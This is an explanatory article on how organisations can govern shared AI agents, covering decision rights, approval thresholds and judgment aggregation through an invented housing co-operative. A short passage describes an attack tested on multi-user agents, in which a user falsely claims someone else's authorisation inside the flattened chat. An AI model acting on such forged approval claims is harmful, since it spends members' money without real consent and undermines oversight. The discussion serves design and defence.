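# Shared AI agents in organisations: how a group can direct one agent and answer for it

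## What a shared organisational agent is

A shared organisational agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts for an organisation and takes direction from several people, who may disagree. An accounts department might use one to prepare the month-end books, or a sales team to sort enquiries and draft replies. Large AI companies released such products during 2026. Unlike the user of a private assistant, a group that shares an agent has to settle who may instruct it and who answers for it when two people give it conflicting instructions.

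People in the AI industry use the word "agent" loosely. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text. It becomes an AI agent when someone connects it to tools, such as a mailbox or a payment system, and lets it carry out a task in several steps without new instructions at each one. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) makes much the same distinction between a chatbot, which answers prompts, and its agents, which can run code, use connected apps, remember what they have learned and continue work across multiple steps. The distinction matters because people can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but if an agent books a plumber by mistake, the plumber will come and charge for the visit.

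An agent is shared when more than one person is entitled to direct it. Each of them is a controller, meaning a person or body that may configure, instruct, overrule or stop the agent (data-protection law uses the word differently). A controller need not be a principal, which in economics and law is the party on whose behalf an agent acts. A shared agent may have a single principal, the organisation, for which many controllers speak, or several principals with interests of their own. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats every user as an independent principal. *ORG-AGENT* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one shared agent that serves multiple users, which is a weaker condition than taking direction from them, just as a ticket machine serves passengers who cannot change the fares.

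A hypothetical housing co-operative has 60 members, who elect a board of five, including a treasurer, and the co-operative employs a paid manager. The manager set up an agent that answers members' questions, such as when the lift will work again or who pays for a broken window, and orders repairs from a yearly budget of €120,000. Members, the manager and the board write to it privately or in a group chat that all 60 members can read. Formally, the agent has one principal, the co-operative. But the co-operative includes both a member with a leaking ceiling and a treasurer dealing with an overspent quarter, and they want different things from the agent.

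### Neighbouring arrangements

A personal assistant answers to one person. If each of the five board members in the invented co-operative had one, there would be five agents, and any quarrel would still be among the five people. A personal assistant may also talk to other people. For example, the manager's assistant might write to all 60 members to find a date for the boiler inspection. The members would be sources, because they would supply information while only the manager directed the assistant. Yang and colleagues class this kind of information-gathering as a single-principal case, and they note that much of the earlier research on "multi-user" systems studied only such cases.

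A bot that many people use but one person directs is harder to classify. If only the manager writes the instructions for a chatbot that explains the house rules, the members are its users and the manager is its only controller. If the manager then connects it to the repairs budget, so that a member's message can send out a plumber, members are directing the agent too, even if the instructions haven't changed and the settings page lists them only as users. Whose messages can cause an action is a better test of who directs the agent than who wrote its configuration.

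Agents can be shared to slightly different degrees, as two features that OpenAI released on 29 September 2026 show. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) describe an @ChatGPT that people can mention in a Slack or Microsoft Teams channel (both are workplace chat services). Colleagues share the use of it, while administrators write its instructions and choose its connections. In "team tasks", authorised teammates also share the authorship, updating the standing instructions of a recurring job together so that its upkeep does not depend on one person.

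A shared agent takes direction from several people, whereas a system of many agents can take direction from one. Grok Bot, from Elon Musk's company xAI, lets one user run several bots and appoint one of them "chief of staff" over specialists for expenses, recruiting or the inbox. According to Business Today's *xAI Launches Grok Bot*, the bots coordinate by messaging each other directly, so the user doesn't have to relay anything. An organisation can combine the two arrangements. The software company PromptQL offers bots that can start and coordinate other bots, and PromptQL's *Bots* also tells customers to invite people "to work with the same bot, not a copy". Colleagues who share one agent have to agree on how it should behave, whereas separate copies could come to behave differently without anyone noticing.

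### Who does what

People who say "whoever runs the agent" are usually treating several roles as one. The right-hand column shows who might hold each role in the invented co-operative.

| Role | What the holder can do | In the invented co-operative |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Supply the model or the agent service, and change how it behaves | The company that sells the co-operative its agent |
| Administrator | Decide who may use or build agents and which tools they can reach; suspend an agent | The manager |
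| Builder | Write the standing instructions, connect the tools, set when the agent must ask first | The manager again |
| Instruction-giver | Ask the agent for a particular piece of work | Any member, the board, the manager |
| Approver | Allow or refuse a particular action before it happens | Perhaps the treasurer, for an expensive repair |
| Affected person | Nothing, necessarily; the agent's actions touch this person's interests | A member's lodger with no heating; a plumber waiting for payment |

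Commercial software already separates some of these. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* lists four permissions that an organisation can grant independently: browsing and running agents; creating, editing and duplicating them; publishing an agent to the organisation's directory; and publishing an agent that works through its own connected accounts, so that people who run it need not sign in with theirs. According to OpenAI's security overview, administrators and workspace owners control these permissions.

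The builder of a workspace agent gets extra controls over it, including the ability to restore an earlier version and to delete the agent permanently, so a team can come to depend on a tool that one colleague can delete. By default, an OpenAI agent asks for permission before every "write action", such as sending an email or editing a file, but the builder can change that setting to "Never ask" for some apps.

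It also matters whom the agent asks. If it asks the person who made the request, that person is both instruction-giver and approver, so the prompt protects the organisation against a misunderstanding by the agent but not against a request that should never have been made. For example, a member of the invented co-operative who wants a new kitchen at the common expense will simply confirm the order.

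One person may hold several roles for good reasons, and in a small organisation this is hard to avoid. The co-operative's manager is administrator and builder, gives the agent instructions every day, and would also be an affected person if she lived in the building. The treasurer may approve spending on Monday and report his own dripping tap on Tuesday. This is fine as long as everyone can tell which role he is writing in, but it becomes a problem if his repair request gets priority because he is the treasurer.

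The vendor is outside the organisation, so the members cannot bind it by a vote. For example, before workspace agents existed, OpenAI's customers could build custom GPTs, which were tailored versions of ChatGPT. In April 2026 OpenAI wrote that GPTs would remain available while teams tried out workspace agents, and that it would soon make it easy to convert GPTs into workspace agents. By September it was planning to retire GPTs and was steering customers towards plugins instead. On 26 October it stopped affected Enterprise customers from creating new GPTs, and its release notes set 11 December as the standard retirement date. An organisation that had built its routines around a custom GPT could ask for a deferral, but the decision was OpenAI's.

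### The products of 2026

OpenAI announced workspace agents on 22 April 2026 and, according to its release notes, began a gradual rollout that day. General availability followed a month later, under entries for both 21 and 22 May. A German article, *OpenAI öffnet ChatGPT für gemeinsame Agenten-Teams*, quotes the announcement but misdates it 18 August 2026.

A team that uses one of OpenAI's workspace agents shares its instructions, connected tools and files, and memory. Colleagues build the agent once and use it in ChatGPT or Slack. OpenAI says the agent improves as they use it and correct it in conversation, but one colleague's correction may also change what everyone else gets. At launch, the agents were off for Enterprise customers until an administrator turned them on. Administrators can see every agent's configuration and runs, and can suspend an agent. OpenAI documents controls over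 who may run, build and publish agents, but no dedicated setting for whose instruction prevails when two permitted users want opposite things. A builder who wants such a rule has to write it into the agent's instructions in ordinary language.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched Claude Tag on 23 June 2026. Fortune (2026) likened it to a virtual employee. A worker in Slack assigns it a task, and it breaks the task into stages, works through them and delivers the result to the team. The team shares a channel. iGeeksBlog's *Anthropic brings Claude Tag to Slack for Team and Enterprise users* explains that everyone in the channel sees the same Claude at work in the same thread and can add context or take over the conversation later. The channel also has a shared memory, which Quartz (2026) reports accumulates as conversations unfold. Administrators choose the channels, tools and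 data. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Launches Claude Tag, Bringing an AI Teammate Directly Into Slack* reports that Claude acts through service accounts, which belong to no individual employee, with access that an organisation owner has set.

Claude Tag is therefore more like a colleague whom anyone in the room can interrupt than a workspace agent is. Anthropic says its own teams use it in shared channels to analyse data, work through support tickets and trace bugs. ITPro's *Meet Claude Tag, Anthropic’s new AI teammate that works in Slack* cites the company's claim, from its launch post, that an internal version creates around 65% of its product team's code. Even if the figure is accurate, it measures how much work people hand over, and a team could reach it without ever having to settle a disagreement about what the agent should do.

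xAI released Grok Bot in August 2026, a version for whole organisations in early September, and Team Bots on 28 September. xAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) describes a team of always-on agents that have their own computers, sign into the customer's existing tools and come back only when something needs approval. The version in xAI's *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026) let customers invite everyone in the organisation, including people without a paid seat, and added controls over access, network and audit. The basic unit is still a bot that somebody creates for a specific job. A bot becomes a shared agent once two colleagues may give it orders, so an organisation with 60 people and 60 bots may still have none.

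### One "user" for everybody

These products use technology that developers built for conversations between a model and one person. Software passes a conversation to a language model as a series of messages, each with a role. The "system" role holds standing instructions, the "user" role holds what the person typed, and the "assistant" role holds the model's replies. Because there is only one user role, when several people talk to the agent, the software has to combine their words under that role, usually by putting each person's name before their words and sending everything as a single user's message. Yang and colleagues found no separate roles for different end users in the interfaces through which they tested 26 models, so they tried three ways of labelling the speakers: the word "says", a colon, and tags like those in a web page's code. Some developers have added other roles, such as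 one for the developer, but these do not distinguish between end users.

Training reinforces this habit. Developers first fine-tune a model on example conversations, in which nearly every instruction comes from a single user. They then commonly adjust it by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare replies and the developers combine their preferences into a single score. A reply gets one score even if a treasurer would rate it poorly and a tenant would rate it highly.

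An agent with a single principal picks the action *a* with the highest utility *u*(*a*). For several principals, Yang and colleagues give each user *i* a utility *Uᵢ* and a weight *wᵢ*, and the agent picks the permitted action that maximises the weighted sum Σ *wᵢUᵢ*(*a*). Rules of precedence and access exclude all other actions before the weighing.

Suppose the invented co-operative's agent can call a plumber tonight at the emergency rate or wait until morning. The member with the leak values tonight at 10 and morning at 2, while the treasurer values them at 3 and 8. With equal weights, tonight scores higher, by 13 to 10. If the treasurer counts double, morning scores higher, by 18 to 16. If the co-operative has forbidden emergency rates without approval, and nobody has approved, the agent may not call tonight whatever the scores. The difficulty is in setting the weights. A more capable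 model can't work them out, because they express a decision about who counts for how much, and that decision has to be made outside the formula. Yang and colleagues test whether models comply with explicit rules and leave the weighing of people's differing preferences to future work.

Better software around the model can make up for part of what the single-user chat format lacks. Zhuang and colleagues point out that stringing everyone's requests together enforces no rules about identity, authority or access, and that handling each request separately misses how they depend on one another. Their system has the model break the work into subtasks and arrange them by dependency, so that, for instance, an order that needs a superior's consent waits until it is given.

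Flattening a conversation has a weakness, because it turns speakers' names into ordinary text. If a member of the co-operative types that the treasurer has already approved her repair, her claim reaches the model in the same user message as the genuine labels. The chat service knows which account sent each message and can attach the labels itself, but the model must still give the label more weight than the claim. Yang and colleagues included false claims of authorisation among the attacks in their tests.

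## Dividing decision rights among the controllers

When a member of the invented co-operative tells the agent that the treasurer has approved her repair, that matters only if the co-operative has decided that such repairs need the treasurer's approval. A decision right is a recognised power to propose, approve, carry out, check, veto or reverse a given kind of decision. To divide these rights, a group can list the decisions its agent makes or could make, sort them by how much is at stake and how easily they can be undone, and give each right to a named person or body.

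The list can start from the agent's tools, because each one allows certain actions. A mailbox lets the agent make promises to members, and a repairs budget lets it spend their money. But this list leaves out decisions about the agent itself. Dong (2026), in *When Execution Is No Longer Human*, asks who writes the standing instructions, controls the tools, decides what the agent remembers, sets the standards for judging its work, decides when it must refer a matter to a person, and can override it. Dong calls control over these settings "architectural power" and argues that one group should not always hold all of it together with final approval. The essay presents no data, but it gives a plausible example from drug discovery, where whoever sets up a shared research agent can make it favour novelty or cancelling projects early, and so influence which experiments the laboratory runs.

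High stakes don't always make a decision hard to reverse, and low stakes don't always make it easy. If the agent posts a member's rent arrears in the group chat, the co-operative loses no money, but nobody can undo the disclosure to 59 neighbours. The manager can probably cancel a €900 order for hallway paint by phone. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes an arrangement that suits cases like the paint order. Under "contingent delegation", a subordinate acts without asking, and the superior may review the decision afterwards and stop it. She will only do so when letting it stand would lose more than reversing it would cost. If cancelling a plumber costs €60, the treasurer will ignore a rival who is €40 cheaper and switch to one who is €500 cheaper. Once a contractor has torn out a bathroom, no discount is worth the cost of reversing the decision,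 so approval has to come first.

Aghion and Tirole also predict that superiors will delegate decisions that matter little to them and a lot to the subordinate. A group can use the same reasoning to divide rights among its members. For example, the day of the plumber's visit matters to the member who has to stay at home and hardly at all to the other 59, so she can arrange it with the agent without consulting them.

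### The four steps of a decision

In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) divide a decision into four steps: proposing how to use the organisation's resources (initiation), choosing which proposals go ahead (ratification), carrying them out (implementation), and measuring and rewarding people's performance (monitoring). The same people usually initiate and implement, because the two steps tend to require the same knowledge. But when these people don't bear most of the financial consequences, they may serve themselves at the expense of those who do. Fama and Jensen argue that organisations limit this danger by giving ratification and monitoring to others. Auditors apply the same idea when they recommend that an employee who sends out bills should not also receive or record the payments.

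A shared agent can run through three of the steps before anyone checks its work. A member reports a dripping tap, and the agent picks a plumber, treats its own choice as final and places the order. This may be fine for an €80 tap. For a new boiler, the co-operative would want a person to ratify the proposal before the order goes out, and someone to check the work afterwards. If the board's only account of the year's repairs is the agent's own report, the agent is in effect monitoring itself, however carefully the board reads it. The contractors' invoices and a visit to the boiler room are better sources.

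Fama and Jensen accept that one person may hold all four steps in a small organisation where one or a few people have the knowledge that its decisions require. The owner of a small bakery can order flour without asking a committee, because she pays for it herself if she orders too much. Small size alone isn't enough, though. The co-operative's manager may know the building better than anyone, but the members pay for her mistakes. For this reason Fama and Jensen expect even small nonprofits and financial mutuals (firms, such as some savings banks, whose customers are in the position of owners) to separate the steps. A member of a housing co-operative depends more on the board than a depositor in a mutual savings bank does, because a depositor who distrusts the bank can take her money out, while the member can't withdraw her share of the building.

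Their evidence is that very different organisations, from universities to insurance companies, have survived with this separation. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of similar organisations with and without it, and it concerns people, who worry about their pay and reputation. An AI agent doesn't pay for what it orders and has no salary to lose, so outside checks on it are, if anything, more important.

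### Formal and real authority

A right to ratify gives little control to someone who can't judge the proposal. Aghion and Tirole call the right to decide formal authority, and effective control over decisions real authority. A superior with formal authority can always overrule her subordinate. But if she knows much less than he does and their aims are not too far apart, she will sensibly accept his proposal for fear of picking something worse, which gives him real authority without formal authority.

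In their model, the superior learns enough to choose for herself with probability *E*, and the subordinate finds something worth proposing with probability *e*. Her choice prevails with probability *E* and his with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Suppose the co-operative's agent drafts a repairs plan each quarter and finds a workable one 90% of the time, while the board learns enough to choose for itself only 10% of the time. The agent's draft then prevails in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of quarters. If a well-informed board would have chosen the same plan 60% of the time, the board approves a plan it would have changed if it were well informed in about 32% of quarters. If the board learned enough to choose for itself half the time, that figure would fall to 18%.

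Aghion and Tirole's subordinate is a person who wants something from the decision, such as an easier job or a better career. An AI agent's instructions can make its drafts favour some options even if it has no such motive. If the manager has told it to prefer contractors that the co-operative has used before, a board that approves every draft in practice lets the manager choose the contractors, perhaps without anyone intending it.

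The board needs to know more about the plans. Telling it to be stricter would not help much, because rejecting plans blindly may be worse than accepting them blindly. Aghion and Tirole note that company directors who get involved only once they receive the documents usually have to approve the annual report, because they have no time to examine it. They also find that superiors rubber-stamp more when they are overloaded or a decision is urgent. A board that sees five large repairs two weeks ahead therefore has more real authority than one that gets 90 small ones the night before.

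Even an uninformed superior can use her formal authority to get information, by withholding approval until her subordinate supplies facts that rule out the worst options. The co-operative's board could refuse to approve any large repair without two quotes and a photograph of the damage.

The board can roughly measure its real authority by counting how often it overrules the agent. Aghion and Tirole warn that this count needs correcting, because a subordinate who expects a refusal won't make the proposal. Similarly, an agent the board has often corrected may be drafting what the board wants. Board members could occasionally write down their own choice before opening the draft, then compare the two.

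People may also pay less attention as the agent gets better. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, by Athey, Bryan and Gans, models an organisation that can give a decision to a person or to an AI. When the organisation needs the person to make an effort, it is more likely to leave the decision with that person, and it invests less in making the AI reliable. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) also warns that people who rely on an AI may stop paying attention. The model's result is theoretical, and it would be odd to buy a worse agent just to keep the treasurer attentive. But it is a reason to give him a few decisions of his own instead of asking him to approve hundreds of the agent's.

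### A rights table for the co-operative

The table below shows how the invented co-operative divides its decision rights. The charter sets out in writing the purposes, limits and procedures that the group gives the agent. The sums and time limits are illustrative.

| Decision | Who proposes | Who approves | Who carries it out | Who checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine repair, up to €1,000 | Any member | Nobody in advance; the manager may cancel | The agent | The treasurer, each month, from the contractors' invoices |
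| Large repair, above €1,000 | The manager or the agent | Three of the five board members; one is enough for a burst pipe | The agent | Two members from outside the board, who see the invoice and the work |
| Change to the charter | Any member or the board | The members, by vote | The manager | A board member, who compares the agent's actual instructions with the text that the members adopted |
| Access to members' records | The manager | The board, for a stated purpose and period | The manager | A board member, who reads the access log each quarter |
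| Suspension of the agent | Anyone who notices a fault | Nobody; the manager or any board member may suspend it alone | Whoever decides to suspend it | The board, within two days; restarting takes three votes |
| Change of vendor | The manager or the board | Four of the five board members, after telling the members | The manager | The treasurer, who confirms that the old vendor's access has ended |

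Nobody should approve or check a decision that benefits them personally. When the treasurer reports his own dripping tap, another board member checks the repair invoice.

The members vote on very little here. Fama and Jensen describe the same pattern in large corporations, where shareholders generally keep votes on matters such as board membership, the choice of auditor, mergers and new share issues, and delegate the rest. The co-operative's members keep the right to approve changes to the charter because it governs everything the agent does. But the manager has the password and could change the agent's instructions without asking anybody. Unless someone compares the installed text with the version the members adopted, they have only formal authority over changes.

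A list of rights also has to specify who takes over the agent when its builder leaves. The manager built the co-operative's agent under her own account. If she resigns and the co-operative closes that account, the agent may lose its connections and fail to order the yearly boiler inspection. If the account stays open, a former employee can still rewrite the instructions of an agent that spends €120,000 a year.

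It's safer to attach ownership to the manager's post than to the manager. During a vacancy, the treasurer could hold it, and the agent could keep answering questions but need a board member's approval for every order. The outgoing manager should hand over a list of the agent's instructions, accounts, scheduled jobs, stored memory and unfinished orders, and the treasurer should remove her access on her last day. Her successor will have formal authority to change the instructions but won't know the reasons for them, so she will probably leave them alone. A short note beside each instruction, recording who asked for it and why, would help her judge which ones still make sense.

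Ownership can also expire while the builder is still there. Fama and Jensen point out that universities generally appoint deans and presidents for fixed terms, which trigger an evaluation when they end. If the manager's ownership of the agent lapsed every two years unless the board renewed it, the board would have to review the agent even when nothing had gone wrong.

### How many approvals to require

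An approval threshold is the number *k* of *n* controllers who must agree before the agent acts. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, study how the choice of *k* trades one mistake against another. A low threshold lets through more bad projects, and a high one blocks more good ones. If each of *n* people independently approves a given project with probability *p*, the chance that at least *k* of them approve it is

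P(*k*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* people out of *n*.

Suppose each of the co-operative's five board members approves a bad order with probability 0.2 and approves a good order within a day with probability 0.7. The remaining 0.3 covers members who wrongly refuse or are on holiday.

| Approvals required | Bad orders that pass | Good orders that pass within a day |
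|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 67.2% | 99.8% |
| 2 of 5 | 26.3% | 96.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 83.7% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 52.8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 16.8% |

Requiring two approvals instead of one blocks a large share of the bad orders and delays few of the good ones. Requiring all five approvals stops almost every order.

In Sah and Stiglitz's model, the best threshold depends on a ratio, which is the share of bad projects times the loss from one, divided by the share of good projects times the gain from one. With this board's probabilities, their condition requires no approvals when the ratio is below about 0.007, one approval up to 0.07, two up to 0.65, three up to 6 and four up to 56. If one large repair in five is a bad idea, and a bad one loses as much as a good one gains, the ratio is 0.25 and two approvals are best. If a bad one loses four times as much, the ratio is 1 and the board should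 require three. With burst pipes, perhaps 19 calls in 20 are genuine, and leaving a pipe to run may cost as much as sending a plumber for nothing. The ratio is then about 0.05, so one approval is enough.

These figures assume that the board members make their mistakes independently, which is less likely with a shared agent. If all five members read only the agent's summary of each order, a misleading summary may cause them all to make the same mistake. If their errors coincide completely, either all five approve a bad order or none does, and a bad order passes 20% of the time at every threshold *k*. That is better than the 67.2% at a threshold of one, because there are no longer five separate chances of a mistake, but more than three times the 5.8% that the board expected at a threshold of three. If the errors coincide in half of the cases and are independent in the rest, 12.9% of bad orders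 pass at a threshold of three, and even requiring unanimity only reduces this to 10%.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, argue that the independence of people's opinions depends on what causes those opinions, including the evidence they share and how they influence one another. Five board members who never speak to each other can therefore still share an error if the agent is their only source.

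The 20% is also optimistic if someone wrote the summary to deceive. In February 2025 thieves took $1.46 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, although several people had to approve the transfer. According to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM, the attackers altered the web page the signers used so that it showed a legitimate transaction, and the signers approved the transfer without checking the full details on a separate hardware device. The co-operative could ask one approver to read the contractor's quote and another to speak to the member who reported the damage, so that neither starts from the agent's summary.

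Sah and Stiglitz treat each person's error rate as fixed and show that this is reasonable under certain conditions. In practice, people may read less carefully when they know that four others are reading too. Aghion and Tirole find something similar when several partners share the benefit of checking a subordinate. Each partner gains only a fraction of the benefit, so together they often check less than one would alone, although more checkers can help if the work becomes very burdensome for one person. If requiring three approvals made each board member careless enough to approve bad orders with probability 0.4, the board would pass 31.7% of them. It would do better to require only two approvals from members who stayed careful, which would let through 26.3%.

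The agent can send an order for approval to all five members at once, or to the treasurer first and to the others only if he agrees. Asking in sequence spares the others from reading orders the treasurer refuses, but each step adds a delay. If the order is urgent, such as a repair to a leaking roof, the agent should ask everyone at once.

### Owner, committee, members' vote or stop button

Many organisations would prefer to put one person in charge of the agent. A single accountable owner can answer quickly and remember why the agent has each instruction, and members know whom to contact. But the owner is sometimes ill, and if she also built the agent and reviews its work, nobody else can notice her mistakes. On the figures above, one person approves 20% of bad orders and 70% of good ones.

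A committee that requires three votes out of five does better on both counts, at 5.8% and 83.7%, if its members judge independently. If they all rely on the agent's summary, they pass as many bad orders as one person would and take up five people's time. Fama and Jensen add that a board makes it harder for the people who manage decisions to collude with those who control them. However, a member can feel powerless when the committee decides against her judgement. Sah and Stiglitz suggest that this is unavoidable, because more important decisions require more approvals, so each approval counts for less. Committee members can also want different things, and Aghion and Tirole note that a subordinate may then play his superiors off against each other. With a shared agent, a board member who dislikes the answer the chairwoman got could ask again in different words.

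A vote of all the members gives the decision to the people who will live with it. It may also produce better decisions, at least on questions that have a right answer. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) surveys mathematical results in which large groups of voters tend to outperform small ones in suitable circumstances. But 60 people who have all read the same summary from the agent may have little more information than one person who has read it. Votes are also slow, their outcome can depend on how the organisers frame the options, and people may not turn up. Fama and Jensen cite a case in which only four depositors in total attended the annual meetings of two savings and loan associations in more than a decade. Members of a housing co-operative live in the building, so their turnout would probably be higher for a vote on the charter, though perhaps not for a choice between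 two brands of boiler.

Stopping the agent should require fewer votes than letting it act, since a pause is usually easier to reverse than a bad order. Suppose each of five board members independently has a 0.7 probability of noticing a serious fault and responding within a day. If any one of them may stop the agent, the board catches 99.8% of faults, against 83.7% if three must agree. But letting any one member stop the agent also produces many false alarms. If each member has a 0.2 probability of stopping it over a harmless oddity, the agent will be stopped 67.2% of the time such an oddity occurs.

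Someone who can stop the agent alone can also use that power to veto its decisions. A board member could, for example, suspend the agent each time it is about to order a repair he opposes. The co-operative therefore lets three board members restart it. An automatic restart after two days would limit the veto further, but it could also bring back a faulty agent while the board is on holiday. The agent doesn't order repairs while it is stopped, so the manager should put a plumber's phone number on the notice board in the hall.

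## Turning many members' views into one charter

The members of the invented co-operative have the right to approve the charter, but they first need a text. They can vote on each rule separately, talk until most of them accept one text, ask somebody to draft it, or let the agent infer what they want from their behaviour.

Voting rule by rule gives every member an equal say, but nobody checks that the rules fit together. Discussion, with or without an AI system to mediate, lets members hear reasons and change their minds, but it takes time, and the people who talk most may end up deciding the text. A single drafter can write something coherent quickly, but she also decides what to leave out. Inferring members' preferences avoids meetings, but it may leave members with no text to read, and people who know the agent is learning from them can change their behaviour to influence it. Groups can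 also combine these methods. For example, the co-operative's manager could write a draft, a meeting could amend it, and all 60 members could vote on the result.

### Three board members and one gutter

Suppose that, under the charter, the co-operative orders a large repair between quarterly plans if it is both urgent and affordable, and otherwise leaves it for the next plan. A gutter has cracked. To keep the example small, only three board members vote, by simple majority.

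| | Is it urgent? | Is it affordable? | Order it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member applies the rule correctly. Yet a majority thinks the repair is urgent, a majority thinks it is affordable, and a majority thinks the co-operative shouldn't order it. Together, these views contradict the rule that all three members accept. The philosophers List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts, where most judges may find that a contract was valid and most may find that the defendant's conduct would breach such a contract, but only a minority finds the defendant liable.

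Whoever designed the voting form may have decided whether the gutter gets repaired without realising it, because the agent's decision depends on which votes the form sends it. If it receives only the answers on urgency and affordability, it applies the rule and orders the repair. If it receives only the last column, it doesn't order the repair. If it receives all three columns, its instructions contradict each other, and it could do either and give a reasonable-sounding explanation.

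In a premise-based procedure, the board votes on the reasons and the rule settles the order, whereas in a conclusion-based procedure the board votes only on the order and members don't have to state their reasons. The premise-based procedure gives the agent reasons it can apply to the next gutter, but it can also produce a decision that nobody wants. List and Pettit describe three workers at an employee-owned company who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Separate majorities think that the danger is serious, that the device would work, and that the loss of pay is bearable. But each worker rejects one of these points, so all three vote against the purchase, even though it would pass under the premise-based procedure.

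The two procedures also lead to different mistakes. Suppose each of the three board members independently judges each question correctly 70% of the time. The board then orders 61% of the repairs that are urgent and affordable if it votes on the premises, and 49% if it votes on the conclusion. But voting on the premises also means ordering 17% of the repairs that are urgent but too expensive, compared with 11% when voting on the conclusion. A board that worries more about rotting walls than about overspending therefore has some reason to vote on the premises.

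That assumes people vote honestly. Dietrich and List, in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), show that a premise-based vote can easily go wrong if they don't. B thinks the gutter is urgent but doesn't want to order the repair. If he votes "not urgent", urgency loses two to one and the group doesn't order it. C can do the same by voting "not affordable". In a conclusion-based vote, neither gains by lying. Dietrich and List also find that if people care only about the outcome, the two procedures lead to the same decisions in equilibrium. The premise-based procedure therefore works best with people who want the group to get the reasons right.

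A charter is a kind of premise-based procedure. Members agree on general rules, and the agent applies them to cases nobody had in mind, so it will sometimes order something that most members would have refused. A direct vote on large orders limits the damage, which is why the co-operative counts board members' approvals of the order itself when it applies its approval threshold.

The same problem can build up over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. The co-operative's members could vote in spring to freeze the monthly charges, in summer to have every lift fault repaired within a day, and in autumn to keep the gardener. Each vote could pass comfortably, but together they could leave the agent with a charter it can't follow.

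### What the impossibility theorems rule out

List and Pettit prove that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure that meets three conditions can always produce a set of judgments that is complete and consistent and includes everything that follows from it. The procedure must accept any combination of rational individual views (universal domain), ignore who holds which view (anonymity), and decide every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone (systematicity).

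A group can avoid this problem by relaxing one of these requirements, and List and Pettit's escape routes resemble the ways of writing a charter. Discussion may bring views closer together. If B persuades C that the gutter is urgent, A and C accept both premises and the order, and the contradiction disappears. More generally, an odd number of people will reach a consistent result by majority vote if they can line up so that, on every question, all who say yes are on one side and all who say no are on the other. The group then adopts the views of the person in the middle. But List and Pettit acknowledge doubts about whether discussion has this effect.

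Giving one person authority also works, but it makes the members unequal. A milder version lets that person decide only when the votes contradict each other, and allows members to appeal. The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity, because it treats some questions as more basic than others, and members may disagree about which ones are. The group can also require larger majorities and accept that some questions will stay open. With *k* connected questions, a majority of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* on each prevents contradictions. For urgency, affordability and the order, *k* is 3, so the threshold is more than two thirds, or at least four votes on a board of five. With only A, B and C voting, all three would have to agree, so they would settle none of the questions about the gutter.

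An older theorem, by the economist Kenneth Arrow, concerns rankings. Suppose the co-operative's members must choose how the agent orders its repair queue. Twenty members rank "oldest request first" above "most urgent first" above "cheapest first". Another 20 prefer urgent, then cheapest, then oldest, and the last 20 prefer cheapest, then oldest, then urgent. Members prefer oldest to urgent, urgent to cheapest, and cheapest to oldest, each time by 40 votes to 20. If the chairwoman holds a vote between two options and then another between the winner and the third, she can get any result by choosing the first pair.

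Arrow asked whether any procedure could turn individual rankings into a group ranking while meeting five conditions, which Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out:

- It works whatever rankings people have (unrestricted domain).
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle like the one above (social ordering).
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group (weak Pareto).
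- There is nobody whose strict preferences the group always follows (nondictatorship).
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

He proved that, with more than two options, no procedure meets all five. Some writers conclude that the idea of a will of the people is incoherent, while others think the conditions are too strict, especially the last.

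The co-operative doesn't need a procedure that works for every possible set of preferences. When members disagree along a single scale, such as how much the agent may spend without approval, majority voting can work well. Suppose the five board members' favourite limits are €300, €500, €1,000, €1,500 and €5,000, and each likes a limit less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Then a majority prefers €1,000 to any other limit. An even number of voters can still produce ties, but adding a fixed extra ballot, agreed in advance, can prevent them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports evidence that deliberation sometimes brings preferences closer to this pattern. The co-operative could also avoid Arrow's result by asking members for grades as well as rankings, because the procedures Arrow's theorem covers use no information about how strongly people feel.

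The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to voting rules that always pick a single winner from three or more options, each of which can win. If nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences under such a rule, the rule is a dictatorship (Endriss, 2024, *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*). The theorem doesn't cover random rules, and it doesn't hold when there are only two options. It also doesn't show how often people will have both the information and the desire to misreport. For choices along a single scale, such as the spending limit, some rules give nobody a reason to lie.

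A yes-or-no vote on a finished charter therefore avoids both Arrow's theorem and this one. But somebody still has to make the difficult choices that narrow hundreds of possible charters down to one. The co-operative can limit the drafter's power by letting members propose amendments before the final vote, although the order of the votes on those amendments may affect the result.

### Letting the agent work out what people want

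The members could also skip the drafting and let the agent learn from what they do. In an assistance game, a machine helps one person but starts out unsure of what she wants, so it learns by watching her. She has no reason to mislead it, because they share a goal. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a machine that helps several people. The machine tries to maximise the sum of their satisfaction, but each person cares only about their own, so they may exaggerate their preferences to influence what it does.

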